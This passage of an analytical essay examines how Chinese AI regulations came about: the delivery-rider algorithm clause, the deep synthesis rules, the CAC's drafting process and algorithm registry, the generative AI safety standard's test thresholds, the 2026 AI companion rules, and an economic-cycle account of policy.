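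The public anger is harder to connect to the government's response. In a November 2020 post, the CAC urged technology companies not to turn people into "prisoners to algorithms," which Chuang read as an echo of *Renwu*'s title. But the CAC was talking about consumers, and it published the post the day regulators released new antitrust guidelines for the same companies. The government did not issue specific measures for riders until July 2021. The State Council announced its measures first, in a statement translated in Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*. Seven agencies, including the CAC, followed with joint guidance, which Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021) and China Daily's *Guidelines protect rights of food deliverymen* summarize.

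| Date in 2021 | Document | What it asked of the platforms |
|---|---|---|
| July 7 | State Council statement | Improve the algorithms that allocate orders and divide revenue, listen to workers' representatives and publish the results |
| July 26 | Guidance from seven agencies | Use a "moderate algorithm" instead of the "strictest" one, relax deadlines, pay at least the local minimum wage and take part in social insurance |
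| August 27 | CAC draft regulation, Article 17 | Improve the algorithms for allocating orders, pay, working time, rewards and penalties, and protect workers' rights |
| December 31 | Final regulation, Article 20 | The same, with explicit mention of the rights to pay, rest and vacation |

Sheehan's 2024 paper is inconsistent about when the clause entered the regulation. In one passage he says Article 20 was added between the draft and the final version, and in another he says the August draft already included the worker protections. The second statement is right, since the clause is Article 17 in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The China scholar Rogier Creemers also discussed the draft's rules for gig workers within weeks of its release, in Schoenmakers's interview *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of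 Algorithms* (2021). DigiChina's list of changes in the final version does not include the clause. Between August and December, the drafters mainly moved the duty to protect workers to the front of the sentence and named some of the rights.

Public comment formally opened only when the draft came out, so comments on the draft cannot have produced the clause, and any influence *Renwu* had came earlier. The State Council had told platforms to improve the same kinds of algorithms seven weeks before the draft appeared, and the CAC had signed the July guidance. The CAC may simply have copied into its regulation a policy that the government had already adopted.

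Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry prompted the clause. This is the only direct testimony about the drafters' reasons, and it fits the sequence in the table, since the outcry could have moved the State Council first and the CAC afterward. Sixth Tone's *China Pushes Food Delivery Giants to Strengthen Workers' Rights* also recalled the exposé when it reported the July guidance. But ten months passed between the article and the first measures, and other pressures were building. Recorded strikes by riders had risen from ten in 2017 to at least 45 in 2019. The government was also disciplining the big platforms for several reasons. Global Times' *Catering platforms are urged to improve wellbeing of deliverymen* (2021) presented the guidance as part of a "broader push" against the platforms' unchecked expansion, and Trivium China's *Delivering higher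 labor standards* (2021) listed the protection of workers among the missions of the "ongoing tech crackdown." The testimony is good evidence that *Renwu* drew the drafters' attention to riders, but it doesn't show whether they would have acted on the article in a year when Beijing was on better terms with Meituan.

The authorities were far less receptive to riders who organized themselves. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and soon afterward police arrested a prominent labor organizer. The organizer was probably the man surnamed Chen described in The China Project's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system*. Chen ran 16 WeChat messaging groups for 8,000 riders in Beijing, and prosecutors charged him with "picking quarrels," an offense that the authorities often use against activists. Sheehan regards it as a standard response to social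 unrest in China for the party to arrest the organizers and then try to reduce the grievance through new regulations. If he is right, the strikes may have helped bring about the clause by worrying officials, but their leaders had no part in deciding what it said.

The clause did change the companies' behavior somewhat. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that adjusting the delivery algorithm had been a top priority. Meituan claimed in its public filing with the CAC that its system calculates four estimates of the delivery time and gives the rider the longest. But these are the companies' own accounts, and even the longest estimate could be too short.

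Enforcement is also weak on paper. The regulation sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaking certain articles, but Article 20 isn't one of them, so breaches of it fall under whatever other laws apply. The same is true of the article on promoting mainstream values, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that the drafters cared less about workers. But officials who want to punish a news app have many censorship rules to choose from, while labor law is harder to use against delivery platforms because, as *Renwu* found, riders had no formal employment relationship with them.

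No study has measured the clause's effect on riders. Sun's team surveyed between 1,028 and 1,264 Beijing riders each year from 2021 to 2023, before and after the regulation took effect in March 2022. Their published results cover riders' use of phones and online groups. The questionnaire also asked about working conditions and safety, and those answers would be more useful for judging the clause's effect.

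The pressure on riders that *Renwu* described has clearly not gone away. In April 2026 a unit of the magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek* released a short documentary about riders in Beijing. RealTime Mandarin's summary describes an algorithm that still rewards speed and punishes lateness, and riders who still run red lights. One rider had earned 17,000 yuan in a month, but the others earned between about 3,000 and 8,000, according to Yu (2026), in *Running for Survival*. The authorities then ordered the film removed from the Chinese internet. Two months later, China's delegation voted for the International Labour Organization's first convention on platform work. The film's handful of interviews can't show that the 2021 rules failed, since conditions might have been worse without them.

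### The face-swap scandals

The other regulation, on deep synthesis, began with face-swapped videos of actresses. In February 2019 a man calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of Yang Mi, a younger star. The clip spread immediately and set off an argument about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. He took it down and apologized within two days. In April a subcommittee of the national legislature revising the civil code announced a ban on violating people's rights to their own likeness through "information technology fabrication," explaining that "some ministries" had asked for a response to face-swapping.

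That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Critics warned that it endangered privacy and would spread false information, and reporters asked the CAC's deputy director how the agency would regulate it. In November the CAC and two other bodies issued rules on online audio and video. The rules banned using deep learning to create fake news and required labels on fabricated material. Sheehan thinks they were probably a hasty response to Zao. The timing supports this view, as does a commentary on the CAC's website that praised the agency for meeting the "urgent demands of the broad masses."

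Chinese journalists learned about deepfakes largely from the United States. The first article in state media to mention them, in August 2018, was about a project at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to detect fake videos. After the Face Change Bro scandal, *Beijing Youth Daily* cited a video explainer on deepfakes by the Carnegie Endowment itself. Other articles drew on research from New York University, reports by American think tanks, and a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele had made as a warning. According to Sheehan, almost every early state media article on deepfakes cited American research.

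He concludes that Americans have an informal channel of influence on Chinese policy. The articles prove that American work shaped how Chinese newspapers explained the danger, while relations between the two countries were worsening, but not that it shaped the rules. Face Change Bro and Zao had given Chinese officials their own reasons to act, and several governments could easily have come up with the idea of requiring labels on fake video separately.

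### Tencent's new name for deepfakes

By early 2020 it was clear that China would regulate deepfakes further. This was awkward for Tencent, which owns WeChat, streaming services, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games, and could use AI-generated media in nearly all of them. In May 2020 its policy think tank, the Tencent Research Institute, published a report on the commercial future of AI-generated content. The institute wrote that it was "amateur and unscientific" to call all such content deepfakes, a word that came from a Reddit user who had put celebrities' faces into pornography. It proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) as a neutral alternative.

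The report discussed the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and summarized American and European proposals for regulation. But it also described uses in entertainment, education and health care, and recommended that governments be tolerant and prudent instead of rushing to regulate. Sheehan finds the argument self-interested but reasonable, because the Chinese word for deepfake, 深度伪造, contains the word for forgery and poorly describes things like an AI-generated character in a game.

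The term "deep synthesis" probably came from Tencent's report, since it had never appeared in Chinese state media before then. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee still asked for rules on "deepfakes." The CAC's draft regulation, published in January 2022, used "deep synthesis" instead. The word "deepfakes" appeared only in an accompanying article, which explained that the regulation answered the Central Committee's request.

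Sheehan's papers don't show how the term reached the drafters. He suggests that Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or that experts were already using it by the time the drafters needed a word. The body of the 2024 paper calls the term's path into the drafting process a mystery, but Sheehan is less careful elsewhere. In 2023 he wrote that Tencent "managed to introduce and popularize" the term, and the summary of the 2024 paper still describes companies "successfully nudging regulators" toward it. Tencent's comments to the CAC or the drafters' working papers could settle the question, but neither is public.

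The new word may have hurt Tencent by broadening the regulation. Earlier official discussion had concentrated on face-swapping, but the report covered many kinds of generated media to show how useful the technology could be. The regulation's definition is similarly broad and includes text and virtual scenes. Providers must put a digital watermark on everything they generate or edit, add a visible label where the public might be misled, and review both users' prompts and the results. Companies that only supply the underlying technology have duties too. Sheehan suggests that the report may have contributed to a regulation that was "more far-reaching" but "somewhat less severe" than one aimed at deepfakes would have been.

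He also allows that the CAC may have planned a wide regulation anyway, and the texts of other rules support this explanation more than he mentions. The November 2019 rules, which came before Tencent's report, already covered audio as well as video and did not specify clearly which uses they included. The August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms went further, applying to "generative or synthetic" algorithms of any kind and requiring labels on the information they produced, as DigiChina's translation shows. The draft used the Chinese phrase 生成合成 ("generated and synthesized") rather than Tencent's term, "deep synthesis." The CAC was therefore already regulating synthetic content in general five months before the deep synthesis draft.

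This doesn't rule out Tencent's report as an influence, since the drafters could have read it at any time in the previous fifteen months. But the name and the scope may have different origins. The name quite likely came from Tencent, whereas the wide scope could have come from the CAC's habit of writing broad rules about content. If so, the regulation would have been just as broad without Tencent.

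### Ideas that suited the party's plans

No outsider in these cases persuaded the party to regulate something it had intended to leave alone. The CAC had been acting against the companies involved for years before the Central Committee asked for rules in December 2020. *Renwu* and the sociologists got protections for delivery riders into a regulation whose main purpose was to control what people read. Their complaint also suited Xi's campaign against inequality. Tencent renamed a target the party had already chosen and appealed to the party's desire for innovation.

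Ideas that conflicted with the party's aims did badly, even when they came from the same people as successful ideas or concerned the same problem. Zhang could not keep a news service without an editor. Regulators adopted Tencent's new term, but the company's request for patience did not delay the rules for long. The riders' case is the closest comparison, because *Renwu* and Chen were protesting about much the same working conditions. The magazine asked the companies and the state to treat riders better, which the state could do while keeping control of the remedy. Chen, however, was building a riders' organization independent of the party.

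The outsiders did make a difference. The clause would probably not exist if *Renwu* had never published its investigation, because the party had plenty of ways to discipline Meituan without mentioning riders' rest, and a content regulator had little reason of its own to write about it. But the article also appeared at a favorable time, three months before the Central Committee asked for rules on algorithms and shortly before the campaign against the platforms began in earnest. The authorities removed the 2026 documentary, which covered many of the same hardships.

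## How officials draft, negotiate and enforce the rules

### Learning about the technology

By early 2019 the CAC had punished companies over recommendation algorithms, and face-swapped videos had just caused their first scandal. The agency lacked expertise in AI, so it turned to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which several ministries had set up in 2017 to connect companies, universities and the government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, leads the alliance in practice. At the CAC's request, the alliance formed a committee on AI and online content, which CAICT ran with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

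Sheehan reconstructs the committee's first year from a slide deck the alliance posted on its website in 2020. The committee wrote a pledge on recommendation algorithms, in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their choices and promote a "positive and healthy online culture." It also drafted technical requirements, and by 2020 the alliance was using some of them to certify news apps as "trustworthy." A certificate didn't give a company full legal protection, but it helped the company sell to the government and gave it some idea of where the rules were going. The committee was still gathering information on deepfakes. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe software for making or detecting them and offer any recommendations.

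Companies therefore had a chance to influence officials well before there was a draft to comment on. It is unclear how much of the committee's work ended up in the regulations. Sheehan claims only that it let the CAC learn about the technologies and try out possible rules. Such committees are worth watching for anyone trying to predict regulation, because their projects start early and the same people reappear. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led this one, later headed the alliance's committee on AI *anquan* governance.

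The CAC may also have helped write the instructions that it later claimed to be carrying out. Sheehan credits its "policy entrepreneurship" for the mention of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in the Central Committee's outline of December 2020. The dates fit, since the CAC had issued rules touching on both a year earlier, but Sheehan cites no document showing who proposed the two topics.

### Who holds the pen

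The CAC has more than a dozen bureaus, and which one drafts a regulation affects who gets consulted. A bureau's head may have a circle of trusted experts, or may prefer lawyers to engineers. The final text does not name the bureau, so Sheehan looks at which one collects public comments on the draft. This suggests that the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and that the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the one on generative AI.

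A single regulation may involve more than a hundred outside experts. Some offer general ideas in an informal conversation or at a workshop, and others write reports that the CAC has commissioned. A few experts draft parts of the regulation, sometimes as members of a formal drafting group. The CAC occasionally announces its legal advisers, and some scholars advertise their role, but the membership of drafting groups is often secret. The number of experts is a poor measure of their influence, because it counts a professor who wrote several articles of a regulation the same as one who attended a single meeting.

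The draft then goes through four rounds of comment, only one of which is public. Sheehan describes this sequence for the first two regulations and cautions that others may differ.

| Stage | Who takes part | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| First text | One CAC bureau and its chosen experts | Little, unless an adviser talks about it |
| First internal round | The CAC's other bureaus | Nothing |
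| Second internal round | Other ministries and agencies | Nothing |
| Public comment | Experts, companies and citizens | The draft, and any comments that people publish themselves |
| Last internal round | Ministries and agencies again | Only the changes and signatures in the final text |

Other agencies have a say in a draft before the public sees it and again after public comment ends. A change between the public draft and the final text could therefore come from a scholar's article or from a ministry's objection that nobody outside government has read.

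The official record of the 2023 measures on generative AI does little to show when other agencies won their changes. According to the joint order that issued the measures, an executive meeting of the CAC approved them on May 23, six weeks after the draft, and the order came out on July 10 with the agreement of six other agencies. The order gives no date for that agreement, so the other agencies could have won their changes before the meeting or in the seven weeks after it.

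### What a signature is worth

The CAC often publishes a draft alone and then issues the final version jointly with other agencies. It has good reason to want their signatures, because these agencies enforce the laws on competition, crime and industry. An agency can ask for something in return for signing.

The best example is the antitrust clause in the regulation on recommendation algorithms. Sheehan attributes it to the State Administration for Market Regulation because the clause and the agency's signature both first appeared in the final version. The agency was then in the middle of a campaign against the big platform companies, and that campaign led to changes in two competition laws.

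The inference is reasonable, because competition is that agency's subject, but the CAC may have offered the clause unprompted. The two agencies had led joint guidance on delivery riders in July 2021, so they were already cooperating against the same companies. The industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security also signed in December, but Sheehan doesn't trace a new clause to either of them, so a signature may sometimes mean only that a ministry had no objection.

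### The algorithm registry

In 2016 a Chinese student died after a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. At a forum on the scandal, the law professor Liu Deliang proposed a registry of algorithms that would include Baidu's. Without one, he argued, neither regulators nor the public could know whether the company had tampered with search results for money. Sheehan found no earlier public call for such a registry in China. Liu continued to argue for disclosure, and in 2019 he told the newspaper *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms so that society could supervise them.

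Another possible source is the New York City directory that one of the CAC's advisers cited. The mayor had ordered city agencies to disclose algorithms they use in making decisions, and the directory lists them. One entry describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their students' results with predictions based on past achievement, poverty, disability and other factors.

China has a long tradition of registering things, and the CAC itself had started a register for blockchains in 2019. Unlike the algorithm registry, though, earlier registers did not publish a description of how each product worked. Officials probably chose a registry out of bureaucratic habit, but Liu's campaign and the New York directory better explain why part of it is public. The CAC reversed the purpose of New York's directory, which helps citizens check on their government. China's registry covers private companies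 and gives the state much more information than it gives citizens.

A company has to file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilize people. This test is broad enough that the first public batch of filings, in August 2022, included an app that recommended parenting tips. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a lawyers' guide to the rules, lists five kinds of algorithm that the regulation covers, from news feeds and search filters to software that dispatches workers. The deep synthesis rules extended the duty to file to companies that only supply the technology.

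The regulation requires basic facts, such as the algorithm's name, type and use, plus a self-assessment. A user manual on the registry's website showed that companies also had to list the open-source and in-house datasets used in training, say whether the input included biometric or identity data, and upload a report on the algorithm's security. The public sees only a short, nontechnical summary, because the CAC treats the rest as trade secrets. Officials did not necessarily understand what they were collecting. In a meeting that the *Wall Street Journal* described, ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors and simplified language.

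### From filing to licensing

Companies originally had ten working days after launch to file, so the registry recorded services that were already running. This changed with chatbots, when regulators began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. The 2023 measures on generative AI had only told companies to meet their existing filing duties. At first, regulators assessed models through informal discussions with each company. Sheehan thinks officials were treating the process more like licensing, although the law still calls it filing.

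There are now two tracks. The national CAC handles filings for generative AI services, while its local offices register applications that only call on a model already filed. Each application must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

| | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
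| Added in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total on October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

More services completed their filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the later ones from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filing has also become faster, at least in Beijing, where officials announced in February 2026 that it took two months on average (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

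These numbers show that the system does not keep most companies out, but two months is a long time for what is officially just record-keeping. The CAC's notice counts only successful filings, not the models that failed, the companies that gave up, or the changes officials demanded before accepting a filing. Those figures would be the best measure of how strict the system is.

### The numbers behind "Core Socialist Values"

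The 2023 measures require AI-generated content to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but don't specify how a company can prove compliance. Three months later TC260, the standards committee associated with the CAC, published a draft with specific tests. It allowed less than 4 percent objectionable content in each training dataset and required acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts. It also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse.

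TC260 then revised the document several times. It dropped a requirement for a blacklist of data sources, according to *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. The February 2024 version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, added a security assessment of the hardware and software that a model depends on. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which also issues national standards, approved the current version in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The thresholds below are from a translation of that standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

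| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent acceptable |
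| The model's answers, checked by people and by software | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 percent |

The two best-known thresholds have barely changed, since 96 percent acceptable data is the same as 4 percent objectionable data. "Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight concern political and other banned content, such as inciting separatism or harming the national image. The rest include discrimination, breaches of copyright and privacy, and unreliable medical information, but not a loss of human control over AI.

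The questions a chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't pass by having it avoid politics altogether. The chatbot has to give answers that officials accept, which is harder than declining to answer.

The numbers leave more to officials' judgment than they seem to. A company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and only 50 of them, or 2.5 percent of the smallest permitted bank, have to concern any one political risk. In theory, a chatbot could answer every question about separatism unacceptably and still score above 90 percent. The CAC seems very unlikely to accept such a chatbot, so meeting the standard probably isn't always enough.

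Companies that have to pass these tests also helped write them. The standard lists 41 drafting organizations, and more than half are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. The named drafters also include the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who wrote an officially sanctioned commentary praising China's later rules on labeling AI-generated content. In the policy funnel, scholars and companies belong to the world of ideas, while standards belong to the bureaucracy, but here the same people worked in both. The standard's translators at CSET doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

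### The AI companion rules

On December 27, 2025, the CAC published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft is a good test of Carnegie's account because Singer and Sheehan analyzed it before outsiders knew the result.

China's move to regulate AI companions was prompted partly by an American case. After a Florida teenager killed himself, his mother sued the chatbot company Character.ai, alleging that one of its characters had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The case comes up often in Chinese policy discussions, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. They knew of no equally publicized case in China, though CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* mentions a Chinese teenager who became addicted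 to a chatbot and harmed herself. China had also long restricted video games for minors, and it had a large companion industry, worth an estimated 50 billion yuan in 2025 according to figures cited by Just Security.

Experts had identified dependence on humanlike AI as a risk before the CAC acted. The second edition of China's AI safety framework listed it in September 2025, three months before the draft appeared. In 2023, by contrast, the standards committee worked out its tests for chatbots only after the regulation was finished.

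The draft would have required companies to look for signs of dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm. Companies would also have needed separate consent from users before training models on their conversations. The existing standard lets companies use these conversations by default, as long as users can opt out within four clicks. Almost all companies do use them, so Singer and Sheehan thought this clause was especially likely to be softened or removed.

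Public comment ran until January 25, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened consultation on draft Interim Measures*. Much of the debate was public. In an article that ChinAI translated, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, complained that the compliance obligations were very high and expected AI companies to object collectively. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, warned that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation about self-harm could make things worse.

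Others worried about the scope, because almost any chatbot can imitate a person and respond to feelings. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed a test with three criteria: the system actively recognizes the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it shows a "structured empathetic style." The rules would apply to a conversation that met any two. TC260 had meanwhile invited submissions for an accompanying standard.

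The final rules came out on April 10, 2026. By then the CAC had four cosigners. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists them as the economic planning agency, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The new definition covers only "sustained" emotional interaction. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains that it leaves out customer service, question answering, and tools for work, study or research that do not involve such interaction.

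Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would impose such strict requirements on every chatbot, and it didn't. They reasoned that doing so would damage China's competitiveness, so the result supports their view of officials' priorities more than their view of experts' influence. The definition doesn't adopt Hong's criteria, though it may reflect the general complaint about scope, which the ministries could also have raised.

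The rules became stricter for children. The draft would have let minors use companion services with a guardian's permission. The final version forbids companies to offer them virtual partners or relatives, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). The revision was therefore not simply a concession to industry. The state media reports on the final rules don't mention the consent clause, so they don't show whether companies won on the point that mattered most to them.

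Some of the detail was still missing when the rules took effect on July 15. In Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), Fan Kefeng, vice president of the institute listed first among the drafters of the generative AI standard, named supporting standards as one of the next tasks. Scholars are already proposing revisions. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticize the definitions as imprecise and call for risk tests before launch. They also want the rules to identify vulnerable users by mental condition as well as age. Sheehan thinks this practice of issuing a rule and then correcting it is often deliberate, because it lets officials learn which measures work.

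Companies reacted before any reported penalty. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both announced that they would shut down their AI agent features on July 15. Users had created many of these agents. Doubao's notice referred only to a product adjustment, but Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily that the shutdown was closely related to the agents' long-term memory and assigned roles. Those features can make users feel that they are talking to a real person.

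Companies that stay in the companion business face several other new requirements. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the companion rules as one of several measures from the same few weeks, including ethics reviews for AI and draft rules on digital humans. Certain projects that affect people's emotions or behavior now need a review by outside experts. Of the 133 generative AI services that completed national filing in September and October 2026, the CAC identified only one as a companion service, and it did not disclose how many had applied.

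## How economic conditions change whose advice is heard

China's 2023 measures on generative AI changed more between draft and final text than either of the regulations before them. The CAC's April 11 draft included requirements that no language model developer could meet, and the final text in July weakened or dropped most of them. Chinese experts had argued for the changes, but officials also had their own reasons to relent, because the economy was slowing and Chinese companies had fallen behind in AI.

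### From the April draft to the July measures

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public in China | Services open to the public, with an exemption for research and in-house use |
| Training data | Providers must ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
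| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unacceptable answers | Filter them and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove them, correct the model and report to regulators, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
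| Users' identity | Providers must collect real names | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fines of its own |
| Political content | Must embody Core Socialist Values | Must uphold Core Socialist Values |

The draft required developers to guarantee results on data and content, but the final text required them to make an effort. A developer can document its efforts, while a single invented fact would have breached the draft. The exemption for research probably mattered as much to the industry, because a laboratory could train and test a model without first satisfying the CAC. The final text also encouraged work on chips and algorithms and the sharing of computing power and public training data.

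Officials made concessions on cost and feasibility but kept the political requirement. The duty to undergo a security assessment was narrowed but still covered most chatbots, because the CAC interprets "public opinion properties" broadly.

### Advice or necessity

According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft. Big technology companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month earlier. Singer and Sheehan write that the final version reflected many of the experts' suggestions, but they don't match individual suggestions to clauses, which Sheehan did for the delivery riders. Because the lobbying was quiet, there is also little evidence of it that others can check.

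The Carnegie account also cites an article by Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who later helped draft the standard for generative AI. The article's title included a phrase common in party circles, which the account translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The article came out on July 14, after officials had finished the measures, so it shows how a well-connected adviser justified the softer text but can't show what persuaded the drafters.

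The other possible cause is economic weakness, which may have made strict rules too harmful to China. But weakness alone doesn't explain why the text changed after April 2023, because these pressures already existed when the CAC published its extremely strict draft that month. The United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train AI models in October 2022. ChatGPT appeared the next month, just as protests against the zero-COVID lockdowns were spreading. China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent that year.

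In the spring, experts publicly criticized the draft, other ministries had a chance to comment, and on April 28 the Politburo called on officials to value the development of general-purpose AI while guarding against its risks. The Politburo's statement came less than four weeks before the CAC approved the measures internally. It didn't mention any clause of the draft, but it gave critics an official phrase to quote and gave the CAC a reason to listen to them.

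Expert advice doesn't fully explain the change either, because companies had asked for leniency before and failed. Tencent asked for patience with AI-generated media in 2020, but a demanding regulation followed. In 2023, Baidu and the scholars got much of what they wanted. The comparison isn't perfect, since a company can label a synthetic video but can't guarantee that a chatbot is always right.

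The most likely explanation combines both causes. Fear of falling behind made officials willing to reduce the burden on developers, and the experts told them which clauses were unworkable. A slow economy does not explain how drafters would have learned that language models invent facts. If this is right, the experts had considerable influence over the wording in 2023 and less over the decision to be lenient.

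### Four periods since 2017

Singer and Sheehan turned this idea into a general explanation in July 2025. They argue that China's leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, and reassert control when they feel strong. The state of the economy affects how much control the leaders think it can withstand. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four "eras."

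| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy | Key agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go," 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of around 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, minimal regulation | MOST |
| "Crackdown," 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020 and 8.4 percent in 2021 | First two AI regulations, campaign against big platforms | CAC |
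| "Catch-Up," late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 and 5.4 percent in 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, national AI law delayed | CAC and NDRC |
| "Crossroads," since early 2025 | At the global frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak overall, with little private investment in AI startups | Undecided | Undecided |

The first period began with the national AI plan of 2017. Chinese startups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI companies that year, up from 11 percent in 2016. The science ministry coordinated the plan, and cities competed for companies by offering research parks and subsidies. Leaders thought of AI mostly as separate applications, such as speech recognition and surveillance, and saw little reason to regulate an industry that was still catching up.

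By 2020, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed China had largely caught up with the United States. Growth rebounded strongly in 2021. Beijing fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after its American stock listing, and nearly destroyed the private tutoring industry. The CAC wrote its regulations on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis in the same years.

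ChatGPT then ended the belief that China was level with the United States in AI. Property investment fell by 10 percent, some local governments couldn't pay salaries, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Singer and Sheehan place the softening of the generative AI measures and the decision to postpone a national AI law in this period.

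The fourth period began in January 2025, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones. Leaders regained their confidence, but the economy did not recover. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan call this the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth have moved in opposite directions, and they decline to predict which will prevail. They noted early signs pointing toward control. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened DeepSeek's prospective investors, and some of the company's employees had surrendered their passports.

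### Why the fourth period matters most

Singer and Sheehan's description of the first period contradicts their claim that the economy and leaders' confidence in China's AI had always moved together. Between 2017 and 2020 the economy was growing quickly while leaders thought China was behind in AI. Policy was loose in those years, became strict when both factors were strong, and loosened again when both were weak.

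Two rules fit these three periods equally well. Beijing may tighten regulation whenever it feels technologically confident, or only when it feels confident and the economy is also strong. The rules lead to different predictions only when Beijing is confident and the economy is weak, as has been the case since DeepSeek-R1, so the first three periods can't show whether the economy matters.

The details slightly favor the rule based on confidence alone. The crackdown on technology companies began in 2020, a year of very low growth, although the economy was recovering by the time regulators stopped Ant Group's listing in November. Officials completed the deep synthesis regulation in November 2022, near the end of another poor year for the economy but just before ChatGPT appeared. Neither case is conclusive, because officials may have thought the slowdowns were temporary.

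With only four periods, the results also depend heavily on where the authors draw the boundaries. The CAC had Toutiao removed from app stores in 2018 and issued its first rules on deepfakes in 2019, both during the supposed period of minimal regulation. The authors also switch indicators, giving national growth rates for the first three periods but relying mainly on venture funding for one industry in the fourth. And outsiders mostly infer leaders' confidence from speeches and policies, so they can easily mistake strict policy for evidence that leaders felt strong.

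Singer and Sheehan also mention a reason for leniency unrelated to economic growth. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions, so an occasional forbidden answer about Taiwan does little damage to the party's control. Officials may have relaxed after 2023 partly because they had learned this and had become better at testing what chatbots produce. If so, they may not become as strict again when the economy recovers.

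### Which experts officials want to hear

The cycle fits inside the policy funnel, whose first layer already includes economic conditions and China's standing in AI. The cycle adds a prediction that the funnel lacks: as those conditions change, so will whether officials want experts to help them restrain companies or ease the burden on them. The funnel is still the better guide to what experts contribute and how their contributions reach a draft.

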